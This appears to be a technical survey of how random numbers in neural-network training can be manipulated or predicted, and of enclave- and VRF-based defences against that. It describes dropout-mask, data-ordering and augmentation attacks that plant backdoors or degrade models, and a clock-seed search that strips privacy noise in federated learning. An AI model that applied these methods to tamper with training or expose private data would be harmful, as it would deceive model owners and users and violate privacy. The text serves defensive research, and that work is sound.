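# Trusted execution environments and verifiable randomness in machine-learning training: what they protect and where they fail

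## Random numbers in training, trusted hardware and the two proposed defences

Verifiable randomness in machine-learning training is a set of techniques for showing an outsider that the random numbers used to train a model came from a fair source. Training a neural network uses many random numbers, and the finished model depends on them. Two tools could provide this evidence. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected region of a processor, and a program inside it can generate numbers and sign them. A verifiable random function (VRF) is a cryptographic function whose outputs come with a proof that anyone can check. Engineers built both for other purposes, and *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) proposed them as defences for neural-network training.

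### A training step and its random choices

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training looks for weights that give small errors on known examples, and it does so in many small steps. At each step the program takes a handful of examples, the mini-batch, and runs them through the network; this is the forward pass. A loss function scores how wrong the outputs were. The program then works back from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. The update moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

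$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

$\theta_t$ is the set of all weights at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient averaged over the mini-batch, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which scales the update.

Given the weights and the mini-batch, this arithmetic is almost deterministic. The randomness comes from the steps around it, which Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) list in *One RNG to Rule Them All*. Before the first step, the program draws the initial weights from a bell-shaped or flat distribution, because units that start identical receive identical gradients and never learn different features. It shuffles the examples, commonly again before every pass through the data (an epoch), which determines which examples share a mini-batch and when they are used. It may also augment the data, for instance by cropping or flipping images at random. Many networks also contain dropout layers, which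 set randomly chosen values to zero during the forward pass so that the network does not depend on only a few of them. With a dropout rate of $r$, the layer zeroes each value with probability $r$ and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-r)$ to keep the expected values unchanged.

In DP-SGD, a form of training meant to protect the people whose records are in the data, the random numbers also have to stay secret. The program computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example and shrinks any whose length exceeds a limit $C$. It then adds random noise $z$ to the sum before dividing by the size of the mini-batch $B$. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, write the step in a form equivalent to this:

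$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i \in B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\right) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

The limit caps how much one person's record can affect the result, and noise of strength $\sigma$ hides the remaining effect. Together they give the guarantee called differential privacy. Anyone who learns $z$ can subtract the noise, so $z$ must stay secret. Biswas and Cormode (2022) point out in *Verifiable Differential Privacy* that this secrecy lets a dishonest publisher of statistics hide a manipulated result behind the noise. A check has to show that the noise was generated fairly without revealing it.

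The random numbers used in training measurably affect the result. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) compared thousands of runs and found that, after one epoch, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points when initial weights, data order and augmentation all varied between runs. If those accuracies followed a bell curve, the best of 100 runs would score about 3.3 points above the average on that test set. A trainer who can secretly redraw the random numbers could therefore benefit, at least in short runs.

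### Seeds and generators

Physical noise is too slow a source of random numbers for training, so programs use a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic algorithm that stretches a short starting value, the seed, into a long random-looking sequence. The same seed always yields the same sequence, and researchers rely on this to repeat experiments. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that a fixed seed can make training reproducible if everything else in the environment stays the same.

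That proviso matters to anyone who wants to check a run by repeating it. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but was not passed to the routine that shuffled the data, so runs with different seeds all saw the examples in the same order. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) also describes a source of variation that has no seed and can only be switched on or off. For example, parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding then changes the sum.

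Anyone who knows the seed can compute every random number generated from it, and therefore the initial weights, the batch order and the dropout choices. Some seeds are easy to guess. Prabhu and colleagues found that Keras, a popular programming layer for neural networks, uses the fixed text "global_seed" as its default seed. A seed taken from the system clock is only slightly harder to guess. If the clock is read to the microsecond and an attacker knows the start time to within a ten-second window, there are ten million candidates (about 23 bits), which the attacker can test offline.

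A generator is cryptographically secure if nobody without the seed can feasibly tell its output from true randomness. This gives no protection against someone who knows or chose the seed. Inspecting the numbers can also miss tampering. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes a generator altered to mislead a test of model robustness, whose output still passed the randomness tests of NIST, the US standards institute, at their default settings. A verifier therefore needs evidence about where the numbers came from.

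### Outsourced training and its parties

Yuan and colleagues describe a developer who sends training code and data to a cloud provider and later receives a trained model, but sees little or nothing of what happens in between. The trainer is the party that runs the training, and the verifier is whoever wants evidence about the run, who may be the customer, an auditor or a regulator.

A trainer may cheat to save money. For example, a provider of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) could do only part of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an earlier check, based on marked examples planted in the data, that catches only providers who skip the job entirely. A trainer may also have a reason to break one particular rule. In a scenario from Ge and colleagues, a company has promised its users and a regulator that it will use DP-SGD, but the privacy noise makes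 its model worse, so it would like to add less. Even if the provider is honest, a rogue employee or a poisoned software package can change the random choices without the provider's knowledge.

Evidence about a training run relies on a few standard cryptographic tools. A hash function condenses data of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Only the holder of a private key can compute a digital signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A commitment is a published value, usually a hash, that ties its publisher to some data without revealing the data. A committed seed has to be hashed together with a long random string, or an outsider could hash every likely seed and compare the results with the commitment. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that writes a record for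 every update, with commitments to the training data and to the weights before and after. It chains the records by hashes and signatures so that nobody can alter one later without detection.

### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary machine, the operating system can read and alter anything a program does. On a cloud machine, so can the hypervisor, the software that runs the customers' virtual machines. A TEE is meant to prevent this, so that the user has to trust only the chip, its firmware and the code inside the TEE. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists two main properties of a TEE: isolation from the rest of the machine, and remote attestation, which lets a remote party verify what code is running.

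*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how attestation works in AMD's TEE for virtual machines. While the virtual machine loads, a separate security processor on the chip hashes the contents of each memory page, then hashes the result together with the page's address, its permissions and the running value from the previous pages. The final value, called the measurement, changes if any byte or the order of the pages changes. Once the virtual machine is running, code inside it can request a report and supply 64 bytes of its own choosing. The security processor returns a report containing the measurement, the firmware versions and those 64 bytes, signed with a key derived from secrets in the chip. The verifier checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

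The 64 bytes make this useful for a randomness service. If the verifier sends a fresh random challenge and finds it in the report, the report cannot be old. If the code inside generates a signing key and puts a hash of the public key there, the verifier learns that the key belongs to code with that measurement. The verifier can then accept signatures on random numbers without a new report each time, as long as the code never reveals the private key.

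A measurement identifies code but doesn't show that the code behaves well. It also doesn't cover anything the machine loads after booting. To find out what code a measurement identifies, someone has to rebuild the program from source and get the same value. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 TEE applications and could do this for ten.

There are two kinds of TEE. An enclave, such as Intel's SGX, protects part of a program, and the developer has to divide the program into a trusted and an untrusted part. A confidential virtual machine, such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing software runs in it with little or no change, and Cybernetica's *Machine Learning on Confidential VMs* (2025), which calls SGX the predecessor of TDX, prefers confidential virtual machines for that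 reason. However, the code that has to be correct then includes the operating system and every library in the virtual machine.

A random-number generator is small enough for either, but running all of training inside a TEE on an ordinary processor is slow. For language models, Ge and colleagues found that it took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as standard DP-SGD on graphics processors (GPUs). Some recent GPUs have their own protected mode, but many in use do not. This makes it attractive to keep the random numbers inside the TEE and leave the heavy arithmetic to a GPU outside it.

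### What a verifiable random function promises

A verifiable random function (VRF) needs no special hardware. Its owner holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For any input, such as a training step number, the owner uses the secret key to compute an output that looks random to everyone else, along with a proof that anyone can check against the public key. The definition in *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) requires that every honestly computed output pass the check, and that no input have two different outputs that both pass, even if the owner generated the public key dishonestly. Ordinary signatures don't guarantee this uniqueness. Many signature schemes allow several valid signatures on one message, so a signer could try them until one gave a favourable result.

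The owner can still try many keys before publishing one, unless some rule fixes the key before the inputs are known. Converting a sound output into a training choice can also introduce a flaw. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a scheme for proving that a trainer has removed particular data from a model, proposes using VRF outputs to pick mini-batches so that the trainer cannot choose convenient ones. It converts an output $r$ into the index of an example as $r \bmod (|D|-1)$, where $|D|$ is the number of examples, and draws again when an index repeats. As printed, the formula has only $|D|-1$ possible results, so one example never gets picked, but every proof would still pass.

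### The proposal of 2023

Yuan and colleagues showed that an attacker who chooses which values a dropout layer zeroes, while keeping to the dropout rate, can damage a model without changing anything that existing checks cover. They sketched two defences that protect the random numbers themselves. To prevent the attack, the generator runs inside a TEE such as SGX, which signs its outputs, and the training framework checks each signature before using the number. To detect the attack, a VRF produces the numbers and someone verifies them afterwards, which exposes any that fail. They also considered testing the finished model for odd behaviour, but it is hard to tell from such tests whether the cause is an attack, a bug or poor data.

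They proposed both defences in a few sentences and built neither. They listed the engineering work that the enclave defence requires: splitting the framework, moving the generators into the TEE, checking signatures and alerting the user to violations. They also stated their assumption that the attacker can tamper only with the randomness, so the framework stays unmodified.

This is a strong assumption. A signature check doesn't help if the attacker can delete it, and the researchers report that implementing the attack took about as much effort as modifying the framework. A malicious cloud provider, one of the attackers they consider, has full control of the framework. The VRF defence partly avoids this problem because the check happens elsewhere, but a valid proof shows only that the number was computed correctly, and the dropout layer may have used a different one.

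### Four questions for a defence

A defence that closes these gaps has to answer four questions:

1. Did a fair process draw the numbers?
2. Was this the only draw?
3. Did the training use them?
4. Is the evidence genuine?

A draw is fair if the trainer can neither choose the numbers nor predict them in time to exploit them. With an enclave, fairness depends on the measured code and on whether that code takes its seed from a source the surrounding machine cannot influence. With a verifiable random function (VRF), it depends on how the owner obtained the key.

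Even when random numbers are generated fairly, a trainer can repeat the run and choose the result it prefers. If it runs an honest enclave a hundred times, every run produces genuine signatures, but the trainer has to show only one set. The hardware does little to prevent this, since the host decides when a TEE starts and can stop it at any time. Repeating a VRF with the same key and input gains nothing because the output is the same, but the trainer can get a new output by changing either one.

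The design that Ge and colleagues set out to repair shows why it is hard to check how random numbers are used. The TEE generates the privacy noise, adds it and updates the weights, while a GPU under the trainer's control computes the gradients. The trainer can train a second model without any privacy protection and submit forged gradients that pull the official model towards it. The TEE still generates and adds genuine noise, but the run departs from the protocol. A check on how random numbers are used must therefore also cover the calculations around them.

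A signature proves nothing once an attacker has the key. Asad and colleagues report that researchers have extracted the root signing secret from first-generation SEV-SNP chips using only software, which is enough to forge attestation reports for the affected chips. A patch has since closed the attack's initial entry point. A VRF does not depend on a chip maker in this way, but its verifier must still check that the public key is the one the parties agreed on before training began.

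## Finding the random choices that an attacker could exploit

A defence protects only the random numbers that its builder knows about, so the builder first has to list them and find out what each one decides, who could influence it and what that person would gain. Some are easy to find because the training script calls a function named "shuffle" or "dropout". Others are generated several libraries further down. To find them in the PyTorch framework, Prabhu and colleagues started from a few basic functions, such as those that return a random permutation or numbers from a bell curve, and used a code-analysis tool to list every function that calls these directly or indirectly. Choosing the basic functions still took some manual work.

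Their inventory adds two items to the choices described so far. One is the split of the data into training and test sets, which an attacker could manipulate to keep a whole class out of training. The other is fractional max-pooling, a layer that shrinks an image by summarising randomly chosen regions. They know of no attack on this layer, but researchers have built working attacks on most of the other choices in the inventory.

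### Dropout

In the attack by Yuan and colleagues, the attacker controls only which values dropout sets to zero and leaves the dropout rate and the rescaling unchanged.

Crude tampering within these limits does little harm. When the layer always dropped the first half of each mini-batch, the accuracy of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 82.8% to 79.4%. In the four real attacks, the attacker chooses more carefully what to drop.

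The min activation attack drops the largest values that enter the dropout layer. These values carry most of the information that distinguishes the classes, and a dropped value passes no gradient back, so that example doesn't update the weights behind it. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the network's accuracy stays close to chance, but it recovers quickly at lower rates because the attacker has fewer values to drop.

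The sample dropping attack requires the correct label of each example. It zeroes every value that belongs to one target class, then drops values from other examples at random until the total dropped matches the dropout rate. The end of the network therefore hardly ever trains on the target class. The attack works as long as the target class's share of the data is smaller than the dropout rate.

The neuron separation attack is harder to notice. It reserves a tenth of the neurons in the layer and drops them for all examples except a handful from the target class, so they learn only to favour that class. Dropout is inactive once training ends, so the reserved neurons push every prediction slightly towards the target class. The other neurons, which trained almost normally, keep overall accuracy up. The attack lowers precision for the target class (the share of images assigned to the class that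 belong to it) and raises recall (the share of the class's images that the model finds).

| Training run | Overall accuracy | Target class: precision | Target class: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 82.8% | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Min activation | 10.5% | not given | not given |
| Sample dropping | 74.4% | undefined | 0.0% |
| Neuron separation | 81.3% | 65.1% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), normal | 60.9% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
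| Min activation | 1.0% | not given | not given |
| Sample dropping | 59.7% | undefined | 0.0% |
| Neuron separation | 61.2% | 47.1% | 98.0% |

The CIFAR-100 results come from VGG-16, a 16-layer image network. Its precision on the target class fell from 81.7% to 47.1% with no loss of overall accuracy. However, the neuron separation rows show the best of five attacked runs, while the normal rows show the average of five. Yuan and colleagues justify this on the grounds that an attacker can train several times and keep the best outcome. A cloud provider can do that, but someone who has slipped a malicious package into a customer's software may get only one try. On MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, the same attack lowered precision on the target class by only 2.3 points.

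The attack needs very few examples. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the reserved neurons received an average of about six images over all of training. To confirm that so few were enough, the researchers fed them ten images in just one of the twelve epochs. Precision fell by about 20 points when that epoch came before the sixth, and by less when it came later. When the reserved neurons receive only the other classes, recall falls instead of precision.

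The fourth attack, blind neuron separation, does not need labels. Near the end of a network, the values entering a dropout layer fall into groups that roughly match the classes. The attacker runs a clustering algorithm on these values, waits for a cluster of at least ten and uses those ten for the reserved neurons. The attacker cannot choose which class the attack affects, and it reduces accuracy more than the labelled version does. In twelve single runs on CIFAR-10, final overall accuracy was between 73.4% and 81.5%, and in the worst run precision for the affected class fell from 88.4% to 41.8%.

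Yuan and colleagues argue that a provider could deny the attack, since honest dropout might have made the same choices by chance. For neuron separation, this is possible but extremely unlikely. At a dropout rate of 0.5, honest dropout zeroes a given neuron for all 128 examples of a mini-batch with probability $2^{-128}$, while the attack does this to a tenth of the layer in almost every mini-batch. The denial works only if nobody has kept the dropout masks, the records of which values the layer zeroed. Yuan and colleagues consider recording them all too resource-intensive.

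### Data order

An attacker who controls the order of the data can also do harm without changing a single example. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, explain this by expanding the update rule. For two mini-batches with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at the starting weights $\theta$, two training steps lead to approximately

$$\theta - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

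where $H_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the second gradient changes as the weights move. If the mini-batches change places, the last term becomes $\eta^2 H_1 g_2$. A single swap matters little. But an epoch contains a great many such pairs, and an attacker can look for an order in which the differences add up.

Working out these terms takes a lot of computation, so the attacker instead trains their own small model on the data as it passes through. They leave the order of the data unchanged during the first epoch, then sort it by how badly the small model does on it, for instance from easy to hard. The attack doesn't require access to the model under attack, and its code could sit in the data loader, the file system or even the disk.

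Sorting whole mini-batches cut a network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Rearranging individual examples across mini-batches did far more damage. Accuracy in those runs peaked at 26% to 31% in the first epoch, before the attack began, and then fell close to the level of guessing. Attacking only the tenth epoch left a model about three points less accurate at epoch 100.

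The milder version, sorting whole mini-batches, made almost no difference on a news-classification task. On images, the accuracy losses depended on the attacker reusing the mini-batches collected in the first epoch. When mini-batches were newly drawn every epoch, sorting them lowered accuracy by at most about three points on any of the three datasets. Even then, rearranging individual examples remained very damaging on CIFAR-10.

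Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors this way. A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding falsely labelled images with the trigger to the training data. Here the attacker instead computes the gradient that such images would produce, tries 300 random mini-batches of genuine images, and trains on the one whose gradient is closest. With a trigger spread over the whole image, an attacker who could read the model got 91% of triggered images into the chosen class, compared with about 99.7% with altered data and about 11% with no attack. Without access to the model, the figure was 56% at the same batch size and 68% with larger mini-batches. When the trigger was a pattern of white lines at the top of the image, the attack reached 34% with access to the model and 18% without.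 This method repeats some images and leaves others out, so counting how often each one appears could expose it, but would not reveal pure reordering.

A newer attack of this type is much weaker. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training images and put them first, in an order meant to switch neurons off. Accuracy after five epochs was 95.0%, compared with 95.9% without the attack. They ran each setting only once, and moving 20 images did more damage than moving 50, so variation between runs could account for much of the difference.

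The order of training data can also change which people a model serves badly. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that data order affected fairness between groups more than any other source of randomness it examined, and that choosing the data for the last few updates was enough to steer accuracy for particular groups. Order also mattered in the language-model fine-tuning experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), where later training on clean data almost removed a backdoor, but 100 or more poisoned examples at the very end were highly effective. Someone who can contribute data and predict its order therefore has an advantage, even without controlling the shuffle.

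### Augmentation and initial weights

Augmentation gives an attacker more random choices to manipulate. In *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022), Rance, Zhao and colleagues attacked AugMix, which blends several randomly transformed copies of an image. The blending weights are continuous, so the attacker can use gradient descent to find values that make a genuine mini-batch imitate a poisoned one. Honest augmentation could have produced the same images, and the labels stay correct. Rance and colleagues report that this worked significantly better than trying random mini-batches. They also built a simpler backdoor triggered by a 45-degree rotation. It succeeded on every triggered CIFAR-10 image without reducing accuracy on normal images, but it changed labels, so checking the labels could catch it.

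The attack on initial weights needs no training data. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) rearrange the weights that an honest generator produced. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. The attacker moves the smallest, mostly negative weights of one layer into the same rows, so that the units fed by those rows almost always output zero. In the next layer, the attacker lines up the negative weights with the units that still work, so most signals are lost within two layers. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, fell from over 90% to just over 50%.

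Reordering the weights leaves the mean, the variance and every other statistic that ignores position unchanged. However, in a table of only 100 weights, the chance that a random order puts the smaller half in the top rows is about 1 in $10^{29}$. A test that compared the rows would therefore catch the attack, but someone would have to think of running it.

### Noise in robustness certificates

Random numbers can also mislead people about a model that has finished training. Randomised smoothing is a method for certifying that small changes to an input will not change a model's answer. The program adds bell-curve noise to the input thousands of times and takes the class that comes out most often. If that class has a probability of at least $p$, no change smaller than the certified radius

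$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a probability of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.32, and 0.99 gives 0.58. Noise that disturbs the model a little less than it should therefore makes the same model look much more robust.

*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* attacked the generator of this noise in NumPy, a Python numerical library. NumPy turns each 64-bit random number into a bell-curve value by cutting the curve into horizontal slabs. Eight bits select the slab, one bit sets the sign, and the other 55 give the position within the slab. One attack flips some negative signs to positive, which changes at most one bit of each 64-bit number. Another occasionally halves the slab number, which moves the noise closer to zero.

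The researchers tested both on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The strongest sign attack, which left no negative noise, inflated one certified radius by a factor of 81. This factor exaggerates the attack's effect, because the image's true certified radius must have been below 0.01. With the 10,000 noise samples and the confidence level they used, the formula cannot give a radius much above 0.8. A better measure is the share of images whose radius grew by at least half, which was 28% for the strongest sign attack, 9% for the mildest sign attack and 7% for the mildest slab attack. The largest factors for the two mildest attacks were 18 for sign and 6 for slab. Growth of this size matters because, in earlier work that the paper cites, an attacker who could change an input by 1.5 times its true certified radius had a 17% chance of fooling the model, and a 53% chance at twice the radius.

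### Seeds and generators in common software

All of these attackers choose random numbers, but others only need to know them, and common software often makes them easy to find out. Prabhu and colleagues examined how frameworks and privacy libraries choose their seeds and whether they offer a cryptographically secure generator.

| Software | Default seed | Secure generator |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Operating system's random source; the clock on 32-bit Windows | None built in |
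| TensorFlow | Operating system's random source | None |
| JAX | Whatever the user supplies | None |
| Keras | A fixed text | None |
| TF.Keras (Keras for TensorFlow) | A number from 1 to 1,000,000,000 | None |
| Opacus (privacy library for PyTorch) | As PyTorch | Optional, off by default |
| TensorFlow Privacy | As TensorFlow for DP-SGD; the clock for noise added to combined updates | None |
| JAX Privacy | Whatever the user supplies | None |
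| TensorFlow Federated | The clock, through TensorFlow Privacy | None |

Privacy noise needs a cryptographically secure random number generator, although ordinary training may be fine with an insecure one if its output has the right distribution. Most privacy libraries use the generator of the framework they are built on. Opacus has a secure option, which is off by default because it is slow, and its developers recommend turning it on for the final training run. The option depends on torchcsprng, an add-on that has not been updated since 2021 and takes extra effort to use with current versions of PyTorch and Opacus. Diffprivlib also offers secure random numbers. TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy generate insecure noise without a warning to users.

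The most serious example concerns TensorFlow Federated, software for federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send updates to a server that combines them, adds privacy noise and sends the result back. TensorFlow Federated takes the seed for this noise from the server's clock and increases it in a fixed way each round. If a dishonest participant knows the server's start time to within ten seconds, microsecond precision again leaves only about ten million possible seeds ($10 \times 10^6 \approx 2^{23}$). The participant can generate the noise for each candidate seed and subtract it from the combined update. The right guess removes the noise, while a wrong one adds a second layer and roughly doubles the variance. Because the seed changes predictably, the participant can confirm the right guess in the next round. If one attempt takes a millisecond, the whole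 search takes less than three hours on one processor, whereas a random 128-bit seed would make it infeasible. The participant can then use known methods to try to reconstruct other people's training data from the noiseless update.

### What software alone can do

Prabhu and colleagues built a tool called RNGGuard to repair such faults without waiting for the developers of each library. It relies on Python letting a program replace functions while it runs. The user imports RNGGuard before any other library, and it replaces the basic random functions with safer versions, which are then used by all code that calls those functions.

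RNGGuard has two modes. Static mode enforces fixed rules. If a call does not specify a generator, it supplies one seeded from the operating system, and for privacy noise it switches to a cryptographically secure generator. Dynamic mode also tests the numbers during training. It takes samples of 100, compares them with the expected distribution, and warns the user if a deviation that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

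Static mode slows training by an acceptable amount. It lengthened an epoch of ordinary training from 15 to 22 seconds, and one of DP-SGD by 16.5%. Dynamic mode raised the ordinary epoch to 132 seconds and the DP-SGD epoch from 55 seconds without RNGGuard to 571, an increase of about 940%, although the paper elsewhere gives 650%. Running the tests in parallel with training reduced the DP-SGD epoch to 374 seconds. Testing only every tenth sequence as well reduced it to 108 seconds, still about twice the time without RNGGuard.

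In one trial, the researchers replaced a function that should return normally distributed weights with one that returned uniformly distributed weights. RNGGuard detected the change and restored the correct behaviour. It is a sensible protection against careless defaults and damaged libraries, but it is much weaker against a dishonest trainer because it runs in the same Python process as the code it watches. Whoever controls that process can replace RNGGuard's functions just as RNGGuard replaces others. RNGGuard also gives an outside verifier no evidence. And because it protects only the functions that produce random numbers, it would miss a dropout layer that requests a proper random number and then ignores it.

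### Why tests miss a predictable generator

Statistical tests need large samples to detect small distortions, and they sometimes flag generators that nobody has tampered with. With a million bits per sample, the NIST tests catch even the mildest attacks on smoothing noise. Only about 300 of 1,000 samples passed the test that counts ones and zeros, where a good generator should pass at least 980. But *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* found that pass rates dropped significantly only above 100,000 bits (about 1,600 random numbers), while NIST's recommended minimum for the most sensitive tests is 100 bits. A separate test for a bell-curve shape missed the mildest slab attack even with 5,000 values, so RNGGuard's samples of 100 would be very unlikely to reveal it. RNGGuard would also raise false alarms, because an untampered generator fails a test at the 1% level about once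 in every hundred runs.

Testing a larger sample does not show whether an attacker can predict the numbers. PCG64, NumPy's default generator, passed every NIST test in the same experiment. The paper calls it cryptographically secure, but Prabhu and colleagues correctly list it among the generators that are not. Even a secure generator's output looks equally random whether its seed is secret or public. The tests examine only the output, so they cannot detect whether an attacker knows enough to predict it.

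Privacy audits fail for the same reason. An audit tool called DeltaSiege runs a privacy mechanism many times on two datasets that differ in one record. It looks for a set of results $S$ that is too much more likely with one dataset than with the other, which means that it breaks the promised limit

$$P(M(a) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(a') \in S) + \delta$$

Here $M$ is the mechanism, $a$ and $a'$ are the two datasets, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set the strength of the guarantee. Prabhu and colleagues used it on the noise in Opacus, with and without the secure generator, at six privacy levels with ten runs each. They did this both with and without a fix for a known rounding problem. Over all six levels, the counts add up as follows:

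| | Secure generator | Ordinary generator |
|---|---|---|
| With the rounding fix | 36 violations in 60 runs | 32 in 60 |
| Without it | 59 in 60 | 60 in 60 |

The audit's results depended strongly on rounding and hardly at all on the generator. With the fix in place, the audit even found slightly more violations for the secure generator. This is expected, because the probabilities in the formula describe an observer who does not know the noise, and both generators produce values with nearly the same frequencies. The guarantee is void against someone who knows the seed, since that person has no uncertainty about the noise, but the audit does not test that case.

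### Unbiased numbers and secret numbers

The inventory therefore has to record whether each random number must be unbiased, secret, or both. A number is unbiased if it follows the intended distribution and nobody with a stake in the result chose it. It is secret if the people it is meant to protect against cannot learn it. A lottery draw on live television is unbiased but not secret. If a trainer tries a thousand seeds and keeps the best one without disclosing it, that seed is secret but biased.

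How a verifier can check a random number depends on whether the number must stay secret. If it only has to be unbiased, as with dropout masks, the trainer can reveal the seed after training and the verifier can recompute everything that came from it. Privacy noise has to stay secret permanently, so the verifier needs other evidence. The two kinds should never share a seed, because revealing it to check the dropout masks would also expose the noise.

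The verifier may see the data order afterwards, but no one who supplies data should be able to predict it beforehand. In DP-SGD, the choice of examples for each mini-batch must also stay secret afterwards, because part of the privacy guarantee depends on observers not knowing whose records a given step used.

| Random choice | What an attacker can gain | What the number must be |
|---|---|---|
| Split into training and test data | Missing or unbalanced classes | Unbiased |
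| Initial weights | Lower accuracy, slower training | Unbiased |
| Data order | Lower accuracy, lost progress, a backdoor, worse results for one group | Unbiased, and secret until the data are final |
| Augmentation settings | A backdoor made from genuine images | Unbiased |
| Dropout masks | A model that learns nothing, or one that predicts a chosen class too often or never | Unbiased |
| Noise for robustness certificates | A certificate that overstates robustness | Unbiased |
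| Choice of examples in DP-SGD | Knowledge of whose records a step used | Both |
| Privacy noise | By choosing it, a better model with less privacy than promised; by knowing it, the update without its protection | Both |

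## Drawing and signing random numbers inside an enclave

Yuan and colleagues sketched an enclave defence but didn't specify what the enclave should sign along with each number, where its randomness comes from, or what stops the trainer from restarting it until a favourable number appears. Restarts are the hardest of these problems because the trainer controls the machine the enclave runs on.

### The protocol

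A complete version has seven steps:

1. The enclave generates a pair of signing keys and never releases the private one.
2. The enclave puts a hash of the public key into an attestation report. The verifier checks that the measurement in the report belongs to generator code it has inspected.
3. The trainer publishes commitments to the training data and the settings.
4. The enclave draws a random 256-bit master seed, $K$.
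5. For each training step and layer, the enclave derives a separate seed from $K$.
6. The enclave signs that seed together with labels that say where it belongs.
7. The framework checks the signature and compares every label with its own records. If they match, it starts its generator from the seed. If not, it stops and alerts the user.

On SGX, attestation takes two stages. The processor first authenticates the report with a key that only another enclave on the same machine can use, according to *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018). Intel's Quoting Enclave then converts the report into a signed quote that outsiders can check. *Trustee* (2019), a design for sealed-bid auctions, explains that without attestation an operator could generate the keys on an ordinary computer and pretend that they came from an enclave. In training, that operator could then sign any seed it chose.

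The enclave derives the seed $s$ for each use with a keyed hash, which looks random to anyone who doesn't know $K$:

$$s = \mathrm{PRF}_K(\text{run},\ \text{step},\ \text{layer},\ \text{purpose},\ \text{data commitment})$$

With derived seeds, repeated requests for the same step always return the same seed. If the enclave drew a fresh random seed each time instead, a trainer could repeat a request until it returned a seed they liked. The data-ordering backdoor needed 300 random mini-batches to choose from, and a trainer could get them, all validly signed, by making 300 requests.

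*GINN* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2022) is a working system that uses part of this design. It trains on an untrusted GPU, and at the start of each step an SGX enclave sends the GPU one seed for choosing the mini-batch and others for layers such as dropout. The enclave later regenerates these seeds to check a random selection of steps, so it doesn't need to sign the seeds. Signatures are necessary when someone outside the enclave does the checking.

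Seeds for privacy noise never leave the enclave, which has to generate the noise and add it to the gradients itself.

### What each label prevents

If the signature leaves out any of the labels, the trainer can use a genuine seed in the wrong place.

Without the run number, a trainer could keep the signed seeds from earlier runs and reuse whichever it preferred. The verifier should contribute a fresh random value to the run number so the trainer cannot collect seeds for that run in advance.

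Without the step number, the trainer could save one favourable seed and reuse it at every later step. A dropout layer would then drop the same units each time, even though its mask came from a genuine seed.

The layer label matters in networks with several dropout layers of the same size. Without it, the trainer of a network with 24 such layers could assign each step's masks in any of about $6 \times 10^{23}$ orders.

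The purpose label separates seeds for shuffling, augmentation, dropout and privacy noise. It has to go into the seed derivation as well as the signature so that dropout and privacy noise in the same step and layer never share a seed.

The data commitment stops the trainer from changing the data after seeing the shuffle. A trainer who knew the shuffled order could put poisoned examples in the file positions that the shuffle moves to the end, where they work best. The commitment must fix the order of the examples in the file as well as their contents, because the shuffle only rearranges positions, so moving an example within the file changes when the model sees it.

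The settings also need a commitment that names the random number generator. Prabhu and colleagues found that PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister on CPUs and Philox on GPUs, so the same seed produces different masks depending on where the layer runs. PyTorch's seeding function also accepts only 64 bits. If the protocol doesn't specify how to shorten a 256-bit seed, the trainer can choose which bits to use.

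More generally, the trainer can draw again by varying anything it controls that affects the numbers, just as it could by choosing the input of a VRF. The verifier therefore has to know every label and setting before the enclave releases the first seed.

### Why the enclave signs seeds

A dropout mask for 256 examples and 4,096 units needs one bit per value, or $256 \times 4{,}096 = 1{,}048{,}576$ bits (128 kilobytes), while a seed takes 256 bits. Over 100,000 training steps, the masks for one such layer would fill about 13 gigabytes, compared with about 3 megabytes for the seeds, not counting the signatures.

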